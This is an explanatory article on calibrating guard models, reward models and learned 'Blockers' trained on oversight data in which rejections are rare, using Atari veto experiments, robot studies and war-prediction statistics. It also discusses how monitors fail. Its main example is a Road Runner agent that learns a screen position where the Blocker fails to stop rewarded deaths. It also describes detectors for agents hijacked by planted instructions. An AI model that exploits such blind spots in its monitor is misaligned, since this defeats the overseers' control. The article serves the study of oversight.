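# Learning from oversight feedback in which almost every action is labelled acceptable

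## What calibration means when rejections are rare

Developers of AI systems often train one model on verdicts about the behaviour of another. An overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, approves or rejects an action, a response or a step of reasoning, and a classifier learns from these verdicts to do part of the overseer's work. In many such datasets almost every label is "acceptable", because most of what people ask of a chatbot is harmless and most of what a coding agent proposes is fine. Medicine and fraud detection have long had similarly imbalanced data, and much of what we know about the probabilities learned from such data comes from those fields.

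A guard model is a classifier that screens an AI system's prompts, responses or actions for harm, so that the developer can block what it flags or pass it to a person. Many guards are language models, and their probabilities come from the weight they put on a word such as "unsafe" compared with "safe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of these guards on twelve benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident.

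A reward model scores outputs in place of a human judge. Developers fit it to people's ratings, comparisons or corrections, and use its scores to train another model or to choose among candidate answers.

### A hundred rejections in 100,000

Suppose an overseer reviews 100,000 actions by a software agent, approving 99,900 and rejecting 100. Assume for now that every verdict is correct, so the base rate, the share of actions that are unacceptable, is 0.1%. A classifier trained on these verdicts gives each new action a probability of being unacceptable, and the system flags actions whose probability is above a threshold the developer picks.

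Say that the resulting guard flags 90 of the 100 unacceptable actions, along with 999 acceptable ones. Its miss rate, the share of unacceptable actions that get through, is 10%. Its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that it flags, is 1%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are in fact unacceptable: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. (Many papers give recall, which is one minus the miss rate.)

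Those figures describe flags. The probabilities behind the flags can be judged separately on ranking and calibration. Ranking ability is how reliably unacceptable actions score above acceptable ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn unacceptable action scores higher than a randomly drawn acceptable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A classifier is calibrated if about 2% of the actions to which it gives a probability of 2% are unacceptable, and likewise at every other level. Dividing all of a calibrated classifier's scores by ten would ruin its calibration but leave its ranking unchanged. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that calibration is a property of sets of predictions. If ten predictions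 each carry a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, the set is perfectly calibrated, though no single prediction in it could be.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' rule connects precision to the other quantities. With base rate π, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

The guard above has m = 10% and f = 1%. Keeping both fixed and changing only how common unacceptable actions are gives the following, per 100,000 actions:

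| Base rate | Unacceptable actions flagged | Acceptable actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 64.7% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. An unacceptable action is 90 times as likely as an acceptable one to trigger this guard (90% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds that an action is unacceptable by 90. Even odds become 90 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a base rate of 50% and about −6.9 for one of 0.1%. The flag adds 4.5 in either case.

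The same decomposition holds for a graded score. Williams (2020) explains in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* that the log-odds of an item belonging to the rare class are the sum of a term for the evidence in that item and a term for the ratio of the classes. Changing the base rate without changing the make-up of either class therefore shifts every item's log-odds by the same amount. The order of the items and the AUROC stay the same, but precision falls as the rare class becomes rarer.

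Published evaluations often use test sets in which the rare class is more common than it would be in practice. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in an agent's record of actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They then built their own detectors for hijacked agents, which are agents that follow an attacker's instructions planted in, for example, an e-mail. One detector, a logistic regression, had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.4%.

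The kind of acceptable behaviour in the test set mattered about as much. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a fixed 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% against the ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% against the hard ones alone. A precision figure is nearly impossible to interpret without the base rate and a description of the acceptable items. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for its detectors of failed agent runs, but 87% of the runs in its data were failures, and it warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms.

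### Good scores for useless classifiers

Suppose 0.1% of actions are unacceptable, and a classifier gives every action a 0.1% probability of being unacceptable. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but it gives deleting a database the same score as listing a directory. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses always predicting the average as its standard example of a calibrated predictor with poor accuracy. Calibration is useful only if the classifier can also rank actions by how likely they are to be unacceptable.

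Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, can rank a classifier that catches nothing above one that catches most unacceptable actions. In the example, a classifier that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. The guard that catches 90 of the 100 unacceptable actions is right 99.0% of the time, because it makes 1,009 errors, 10 misses and 999 false alarms. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, an assumption that *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) considers rarely justified. Yet the paper's survey of work from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 found that more than half of the papers at two of them used accuracy to evaluate binary classifiers.

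Measures of calibration can also hide a failure to detect rare rejections. The most common one, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions with similar scores, often using ten equal intervals between 0 and 1. It then averages the gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. A classifier that assigns zero risk to every action puts all 100,000 into one group, with a stated probability of 0 and an observed frequency of 0.1%. Its ECE is only 0.1%, which counts as excellent calibration, even though it misses every rejection.

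Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, trace the problem to the use of absolute differences. Predicting 0.01% when the truth is 1% understates the risk a hundredfold, but the error is only 0.99 percentage points, slightly less than the one-point error of predicting 49% when the truth is 50%. In one of their simulations, they trained a logistic model at a base rate of 1% and tested it on data that contained no cases of the rare class. Its ECE was 0.0094, which was better than the 0.0138 of a well-calibrated model on balanced data.

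Grouping predictions by score adds to the problem. When nearly every score is below 10%, nearly every item falls in the lowest of ten equal intervals, and ECE reduces to comparing the average score with the base rate. Matsubara and colleagues found this with five algorithms on a severely imbalanced set of web pages. The algorithms had ECEs between 0.004 and 0.023, which would suggest good calibration, but a statistical test of each prediction against the frequency observed in its group rejected between 40% and nearly 100% of the predictions.

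The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, has the same problem under imbalance. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, note that a model that always predicts zero scores 0.01, where 0 is perfect, on a test set with one positive case in a hundred. A partial remedy is to compare such a score with that of a naive classifier, such as one that assigns every case the base rate. This comparison is usually called the *Brier skill score*. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists it as a variant of the Brier score, but cautions that rare events have little effect on either version. Accuracy, pooled ECE and the plain Brier score can therefore all look good even when a classifier fails on the rare class it was built to detect.

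### What to report instead

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the share of unacceptable items caught at each threshold, and it reveals failures that AUROC hides. Mosquera and colleagues' x-ray model had similar AUROCs for edema (0.91) and effusion (0.89), but the areas under the precision-recall curves were 0.05 and 0.39, because edema was much rarer. The curve should be drawn for the base rate expected in use, and the formula above makes it easy to calculate precision at that rate from the miss and false alarm rates at each threshold.

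The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a less reliable guide than the curve itself. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that AUPRC improves most when a model corrects mistakes near the top of the score range, whereas AUROC improves equally with every correction. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it may with a guard, the mistakes that matter most are unacceptable actions with low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. They found no general reason to prefer AUPRC merely because one class is rare.

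For a guard that has to run every day, the miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate is perhaps the most practical number. The developer sets the threshold using only acceptable actions, which are plentiful, and then counts how many known unacceptable actions get through. *Structural Baselines* recommends choosing the threshold from the volume of alerts that a team can handle. In the running example, a 1% false alarm rate means about a thousand needless reviews per 100,000 actions. A team with time for 200 reviews would need a rate nearer 0.1%, and the miss rate at that stricter threshold is the one to publish. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee unethical actions before they happen, reports the miss rate alongside precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if its miss rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. It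 describes this bar as lenient, and it judged none of the models ready for reliable deployment.

Calibration needs a separate check among the high-scoring actions, where the scores affect decisions. If the 1,000 actions that the classifier scores highest have an average predicted probability of 8%, a careful overseer should reject about 80 of them. If the overseer rejects only 20, the classifier overstates the risk of these actions fourfold. A figure pooled over all 100,000 actions would dilute this error with the 99,000 harmless actions that scored lower.

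### Imbalance alone does not miscalibrate

The note *Unbalanced Classes* says that balancing the classes before training is typically unnecessary and possibly harmful, and the way classifiers learn gives this claim good support. Many guides to machine learning recommend balancing, partly in the belief that a classifier trained on unbalanced data must give wrong probabilities.

Most classifiers learn by minimising a proper loss, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The most common is log loss, which is −log(v) when the item is unacceptable and −log(1 − v) when it is acceptable, where v is the stated probability that the item is unacceptable. If one action in a thousand is unacceptable, stating 0.1% gives an average loss of 0.0079 (with natural logarithms), while stating 1% gives 0.0146 and stating 0.01% gives 0.0093. Stating exactly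 zero makes the loss infinite the first time an unacceptable action turns up. The average loss is lowest at the true frequency, whatever that frequency is, so the two classes don't need to be of similar size.

The limited experimental evidence supports this. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular technique for synthesising extra rare examples, cites a simulation study in which models without any correction for imbalance had equal or better calibration than corrected models in every scenario.

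*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) summarises a contrary view from Wallace and Dahabreh, who argued in 2012 and 2014 that when classes are imbalanced, classifiers systematically underestimate probabilities for the rare class, even if overall calibration looks good. They proposed computing a separate Brier score for each class. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an error. The classifier that gives every action 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, yet its squared error on the unacceptable actions alone is 0.998, almost the worst possible. The separate score can show that something is wrong with the rare class, but not whether the classifier is miscalibrated or the available evidence simply could not single out the unacceptable actions.

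Whether minimising a proper loss produces calibrated probabilities depends on the model. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case with two equally common classes, one spread evenly over the values −3 to 1 and the other over −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve that minimises log loss is badly calibrated, even with unlimited data and balanced classes. They prove that a model is approximately calibrated if no simple adjustment of its finished scores could lower the loss by much on the whole population. Large networks with ample data plausibly meet this condition, but networks that fit a small training set almost perfectly often do not, because they have minimised the loss on the training examples rather than on the population.

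### Four sources of error

If the model is suitable, calibration depends on the data. The overseer's record may contain too few unacceptable actions, or their base rate may differ from the rate in deployment. Some of the "acceptable" labels may be wrong, and the recorded unacceptable actions may be unlike the harms that occur when the classifier is used.

How scarce rejections are depends more on their number than on their percentage. A base rate of 0.1% in ten million actions leaves 10,000 rejections to learn from, while the same rate in 100,000 actions leaves 100. If the developer keeps a fifth of those 100 for testing and the guard misses 2 of the 20, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. Having few rejections also makes training harder, and in small samples logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of the rare class. Mosquera and colleagues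 found that results for their rarest conditions varied more from one random split of the data to the next. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that when common examples were deleted to balance classes that had differed in size by a factor of 70, the damage came more from how little data remained than from the resampling itself.

If the base rate changes but the make-up of each class stays the same, which statisticians call label shift, every score becomes too high or too low, but the ranking of actions doesn't change. Suppose a classifier is trained at a base rate of 0.1% and is then used where 2% of actions are unacceptable. The odds that any given action is unacceptable are now about 20 times higher, so a score of 2% should be 29%. A developer who knows both base rates can correct the scores by adding a constant to the log-odds. Developers also change the base rate deliberately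 when they train on a balanced version of the overseer's record. The classifier then learns that half of all actions are unacceptable, and its probabilities for ordinary traffic are far too high.

Wrong "acceptable" labels are harder to detect. If a hurried overseer lets half of the unacceptable actions through at random, the 100 rejections mean there were about 200 unacceptable actions, and a classifier that matches the verdicts perfectly will underestimate the true risk by about half. Calibration checks against held-out verdicts from the same overseer won't reveal this, because those verdicts contain the same kind of mistake.

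Unrepresentative rare examples can distort a classifier's ranking as well as the overall level of its probabilities. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. A detector that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. The same method reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo sessions, so the task was learnable. The detector trained on AgentDrift had largely learned how a generator had written the data. For instance, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of the benign training sessions and in under 5% of the attacked ones. Adding a constant to the log-odds cannot correct this error, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

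The same tests included AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts a general language model and had not been trained on either benchmark. It ranked the AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930. But at a 2% attack rate, its built-in decision rule would have had a precision of only 9.6% with an open model and 32% with a commercial one.

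## A classifier trained on human vetoes in Atari games

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn more numerical reward. It usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is a serious drawback if the mistake is hitting a pedestrian. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent such mistakes by having a person veto them, then training a classifier to take over the vetoes.

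An action counted as catastrophic if the overseer considered it unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. Nothing in the three Atari games used for the tests is really catastrophic, so the experiments used an invented rule for each. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote. The agent could avoid breaking any of these rules by changing its action at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games.

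### From the human to the Blocker

For about the first four and a half hours, a new agent played at reduced speed while one of two authors, acting as overseer, watched every frame. If the overseer judged an action the agent proposed to be catastrophic, they sent the game a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The software stored each game image, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it, so every action the overseer let pass became an example labelled acceptable, with no extra effort from the overseer.

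The researchers then paused the game and trained the "Blocker", a small neural network for classifying images, to predict the overseer's decisions. They minimised log loss, and for Space Invaders and Road Runner they also weighted the examples so that the two classes counted equally. With this weighting, the Blocker's raw scores no longer estimated how often catastrophes occurred in play.

This mattered little because the scores were used only to decide which actions to block. Missing a catastrophic action let the catastrophe happen, whereas blocking a harmless one only made the agent do something else, so Saunders and colleagues chose a threshold intended to avoid any misses. They describe setting it very low at first, so that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the game.

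Finally, the Blocker replaced the human and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. When the Blocker stopped an action in Pong, it always substituted "up". In Space Invaders it removed "fire" from the agent's action, and in Road Runner the agent had to choose again.

### Two successes and a partial one

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, the agents for Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also prevented every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

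For comparison, the researchers penalized other agents for each catastrophe without blocking it. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped having them. In Pong, the cause appeared to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while learning something else. An agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers both switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action. While learning continued, the probability the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place even after attempts had become rare.

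### A way of dying that the Blocker had not seen

The Road Runner result came from a later version of the Blocker, after an earlier one had failed. Agents in this game tend to learn that dying at a precise moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. They are therefore rewarded for any death that the Blocker fails to prevent.

The early Blocker kept deaths very low at first. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looks different from others in the game. The agent did not need any notion of deceiving the Blocker, because random exploration produced a death that the Blocker did not prevent,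 and the reward reinforced the behaviour that led to it.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker, and retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Cleaning a few labels can plausibly have a large effect when one class is rare. If a set of 20,000 frames contains 120 catastrophes and the overseer misses 12 of them, only 0.06% of the labels are wrong, but a tenth of the catastrophes are labelled "acceptable".

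Still, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels. The researchers changed the labels, retrained the network and then ran an agent against the new Blocker, and both the training and the agent's exploration involve chance. An agent that happens not to find the corner will have a low death rate even with a flawed Blocker. Retraining several times on the uncorrected labels would have shown how much the result varies by chance, but they report no such control. They also don't say how many labels they changed, or in which direction.

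It is also unclear whether the Blocker had failed because of wrong labels or unrepresentative examples. Correcting the labels may have fixed the failure directly if the 20,000 frames included deaths at the top of the screen that the overseer had wrongly let pass. If they included no such deaths, relabelling could not have added any, and the Blocker must have improved in some more general way.

### The labour formula

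To estimate how much human work the scheme needs, Saunders and colleagues start from the time it takes to label a training set. If the overseer spends t seconds on each observation and the set contains N_all observations, the total is t × N_all. The Blocker, though, needs a certain number of catastrophes, N, and the overseer has to sit through everything else while waiting for them. If there is one catastrophe in every ρ observations, then N_all = ρ × N, and the total time is

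$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

The ratio ρ is the reciprocal of the base rate. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the training set contained 120 catastrophes. The overseer's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The base rate of 1 in 166 was high because the agent was a beginner. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting the same 120 catastrophes from an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human minimum, it would have taken about two weeks.

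As the agent improves, it attempts fewer of the catastrophic actions that the classifier needs to learn from. Watching the improved Pong agent for another 4.4 hours would have added about 20,000 labels but probably no catastrophes (the expected number is 0.2). This would have doubled the dataset without adding information about what to block. Vetoes are quickest to collect while the agent is bad, but those vetoes record the mistakes it makes early in training. The Road Runner agent found its corner after 16 million frames, long after the human had left.

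Vetoes can also keep particular kinds of example out of the training data. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, next to the first of three barriers. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting that barrier, the agent stayed to the barrier's left and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that obtaining examples for all three would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

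The falling base rate lowers the Blocker's precision as well. For a Blocker with no misses and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of justified blocks would fall from about 86% with the beginner to about 1% with the improved agent. This is tolerable in a video game, where the agent loses one move to a needless block, but it would not be tolerable if a person had to check every block. Rescaling the scores for the new base rate would not be enough, because a better agent also reaches parts of the game that the beginner never saw, which changes the mix of examples in both classes.

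Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and a human would have to watch for at least a year. They suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the human only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state. They also noted that faster-learning agents can make the problem worse, because catastrophes stop appearing in the data sooner.

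Some developers make more training examples by altering the ones they have. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) describes a simulated driving system that needed human intervention only at intersections and in turns. To offset the imbalance, its developers flipped and rotated the camera images from the interventions, bringing the data to 200,000 frames. The added images still show only situations in which drivers had already intervened.

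### A follow-up with model-based agents

An agent that learns faster could reduce the number of steps that need oversight. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, using two small grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. Their model-based agent learned to predict the next state and reward, simulated random sequences of actions, and took the first step of the best one. After 200 episodes, they used its successful runs to start off a model-free agent, which learns without such predictions. A human blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, and then a Blocker took over.

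In the water world they also compared Blockers trained on a model-based agent's behaviour with Blockers trained on a model-free agent's.

| Labelled steps | Model-based: miss rate | Model-based: precision | Model-free: miss rate | Model-free: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 69% | 2% | 53% |
| 750 | 8% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 81% | 4% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78% |

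The model-based data gave higher precision at every size. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the model-based agent explored more randomly and so showed the Blocker a better range of situations. The miss rates are too erratic to rank the two methods. The precision figures also depend on an unusual test set. Together with the published accuracies, they imply that about half of the test examples were unsafe. The model-based Blocker with 1,000 labelled steps had a false alarm rate of more than 20%, so if 1% of actions were unsafe, its precision would be below 5%.

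The Blockers' low miss rates on the test set did not fully carry over to the agents' training. The table below gives the number of catastrophes during that training, with Blockers that had been trained on 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Fire world, no Blocker | Fire world, Blocker | Water world, no Blocker | Water world, Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

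In the water world, the Blocker reduced the model-free agent's catastrophes by only a sixth, although neither kind of Blocker had missed more than 4% of unsafe actions in the test. The researchers acknowledge that a Blocker is hard to train for states the agent has never encountered, which may explain the gap. The choice of agent mattered at least as much, since in both worlds the hybrid agent without a Blocker had fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent with one.

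### Guarantees from a few dozen vetoes

More recent work learns more from each veto. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot and stop the run when it became unsafe. Their method stores the state at which each run was stopped and raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close to one of these states.

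A ranking argument determines how close a new state must be to a stopped state to be flagged as unsafe. Suppose there are 25 stopped states and the developer will accept a miss rate of 10%. The method measures the distance from each stopped state to its nearest neighbour among the others, and uses the 24th smallest of these distances as the threshold. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the first 25, its distance is equally likely to take any of 26 ranks, so the chance that it lies beyond the threshold is at most 2 in 26, or 7.7%. This bound holds on average over repeated collections of data, however common or rare unsafe states are, but it doesn't limit false alarms.

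With N unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or 3.8% for 25 examples. This makes good use of scarce examples, but guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% still requires 999 of them. By the labour formula, someone would have to watch the improved Pong agent continuously for about two and a half years to collect that many.

The guarantee also fails if the unsafe states change. Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter flying among obstacles on two sides of a room. When all 25 recorded crashes came from one side, the warning system missed a larger share of crashes as flights moved to the other side. When a quarter of the examples came from the second side, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target.

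They then used the alarms to change the quadcopter's behaviour. The original controller crashed in 52% of runs. Forcing it to stay out of the flagged region lowered this only to 32%, because the crashes moved to the corners of obstacles, which the flagged region did not cover. Using the original controller until an alarm, then steering towards a previously recorded safe path, lowered the crash rate to 14%. As in Road Runner, a fixed classifier changed the behaviour of the system it oversaw, and the remaining failures were ones it could not detect.

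One response is to keep updating the overseer. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a module in advance to detect when a robot arm had stopped making progress and put it back on course. Humans controlled 14.6% of the robot's steps during training, compared with 34.3% under a standard method. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, argue that a module fixed in advance becomes mismatched as the robot improves. Their module learns along with the robot and periodically withholds help to measure what the robot can do alone. The human intervention rate averaged 0.77% over five tasks. This saves a lot of labour but leaves few new human judgements for checking the automated overseer.

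### What an intervention means

The Atari overseers blocked only what they had defined as catastrophic. People who supervise robots and software also intervene for many other reasons. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stalled. Their own action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A classifier trained on such interventions would learn to predict when overseers become impatient as well as when an action is dangerous.

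Labels can also be wrong because of when a person intervenes. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used data from 11,162 occasions when drivers took over from an automated car. Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine, and sometimes only after the car should have reacted. When they take over late, the seconds beforehand look like approved driving even though they contain the mistake. Ren and colleagues therefore treated the six seconds before each takeover as suspect. They trained a model to score alternative paths, including the driver's correction moved earlier, and replaced the recorded path only when an alternative scored clearly higher.

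In reconstructed traffic scenes, the resulting system succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the original and 75.3% for one trained to imitate the recordings directly. In a separate comparison, replacing the recorded path whenever any alternative scored higher changed 78% of the suspect examples instead of 34%, and success fell by two percentage points.

People also differ in how often they intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent and trained language models to predict when a user would intervene. The data had about seven steps without an intervention for each step with one. A rule that always predicted "no intervention" was right 85.3% of the time, the same as the best fine-tuned model, although the model did find some of the interventions.

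The researchers left out one group of users who never intervened, because there was nothing to predict. This makes sense for their purpose, but it makes interventions more common in the training data than among all users. Another group intervened at only 11 of 131 steps. A model tailored to that group predicted the group's interventions less well than a model tailored to a different group, whose data contained 37 interventions.

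The absence of an intervention is even more ambiguous than an intervention. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that an agent trained only to avoid vetoes can settle on any behaviour that never triggers one. Only the best behaviour remains if the overseer vetoes every departure from the best action, but a great many remain, most of them useless, if the overseer vetoes just one bad action in one situation. In one of their examples, the overseer stops a simulated spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and the agent learns to avoid the ground altogether. They address this by starting with an agent that already has some competence at the task, and penalising it for departing from its earlier behaviour as well as for incurring vetoes.

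## Prior correction, worked on data about wars

In any year, almost every pair of countries is at peace, so political scientists who want to predict wars face much the same statistical problem as a developer whose overseer approves nearly everything. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) assembled a dataset of every pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. It has 303,814 observations, of which 1,042 (0.34%) are pairs at war.

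The probabilities that a model learns from such data can be wrong for two separate reasons. Having few wars to learn from makes the estimated probability of war too low. Training on a sample in which wars are more common than in the world makes the estimate too high, usually by a much larger amount. King and Zeng explain how to correct each error.

The model is a logistic regression, which computes the log-odds of war between two countries as a constant, called the intercept, plus a weighted sum of facts about them. The intercept sets the overall level of the probabilities, and the weights, or coefficients, determine how the probabilities vary between pairs of countries.

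### Why a few events give probabilities that are too low

Suppose a model predicts war from a single measure of tension between two countries. With data on hundreds of thousands of peaceful pairs but only five wars, it can estimate how high tension can get without a war much more precisely than how low tension can be when a war breaks out. The lowest tension among the five wars is almost always above the lowest level at which war can occur. The model therefore puts the boundary between war and peace too high and underestimates the chance of war for borderline pairs.

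The logarithm has a similar effect. Suppose the true rate would produce two events in 1,000 observations on average. One sample might contain one event and another three. Going from two events to one lowers the estimated log-odds by 0.69, but going from two to three raises them by only 0.41, so the estimates are too low on average.

For a simple special case, King and Zeng give this approximation for the bias in the intercept:

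$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)}$$

Here n is the number of observations and π̄ is the average probability of an event. When events are rare, the numerator is close to −0.5 and 1 − π̄ is close to 1, so the bias is about −1/(2nπ̄), where nπ̄ is the expected number of events.

The next table applies the formula to several datasets. The last column gives the typical random error in the intercept when the model has no other terms, about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events.

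| Events | Observations | Bias in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Random error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | −0.25 | 22% too low | 0.71 |
| 20 | 10,000 | −0.025 | 2.5% too low | 0.22 |
| 20 | 100,000 | −0.025 | 2.5% too low | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100,000 | −0.005 | 0.5% too low | 0.10 |
| 1,042 | 303,814 | −0.0005 | 0.05% too low | 0.03 |

The first two rows have the same share of events, but the bias differs by a factor of ten. The second and third rows have the same number of events and the same bias, although events are ten times rarer in the third. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point with three datasets in which 2% of observations are events: 20 events in 1,000 observations are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

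The formula assumes one explanatory variable whose coefficient is known to be 1, so only the intercept has to be estimated. King and Zeng call it a rough approximation and use it only for explanation. Real models estimate many coefficients, and their errors can be larger. In a simulation with 20,000 observations, about 30 events and one coefficient to estimate, ordinary and corrected probabilities differed by up to 1.8 percentage points.

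Part of that difference comes from a second adjustment, which accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients. Suppose the best estimate of the log-odds is −5, a probability of 0.67%, but −4 and −6 are equally plausible. Those correspond to 1.80% and 0.25%, which average 1.02%. Treating the best estimate as certain therefore understates the chance of a rare event. In King and Zeng's simulations, adding this adjustment gave the smallest average squared error, although it made the probabilities slightly too high on average.

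Firth's method, a widely available alternative, adds a penalty during fitting that removes most of the small-sample bias. King and Zeng found that its answers almost always differed from theirs by less than half a percent. It also works when a feature perfectly separates the two classes, which happens easily when there are few rare examples and makes ordinary estimates infinite. Williams (2018), in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, summarises simulations by Heinz Leitgöb in which King and Zeng's correction overshot somewhat in samples of fewer than 200, while Firth's method appeared unbiased. Williams also quotes a warning that Firth's penalty tends to overcorrect when data are very sparse.

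Neither correction adds information about what the rare class looks like. Allison cites a rule of thumb of at least ten rare cases for each coefficient, so 100 rejections would support a model with about ten coefficients. When a reader asked how to analyse a dataset with 2 events among 214 people, Allison replied that nothing useful could be done. For a guard trained on 100 rejections, the random error is 20 times as large as the bias in the table, so the bias is a minor concern by comparison. These formulas were not made for large neural networks, though King and Zeng expected their corrections to matter more in models with many parameters.

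### Correcting for a known base rate

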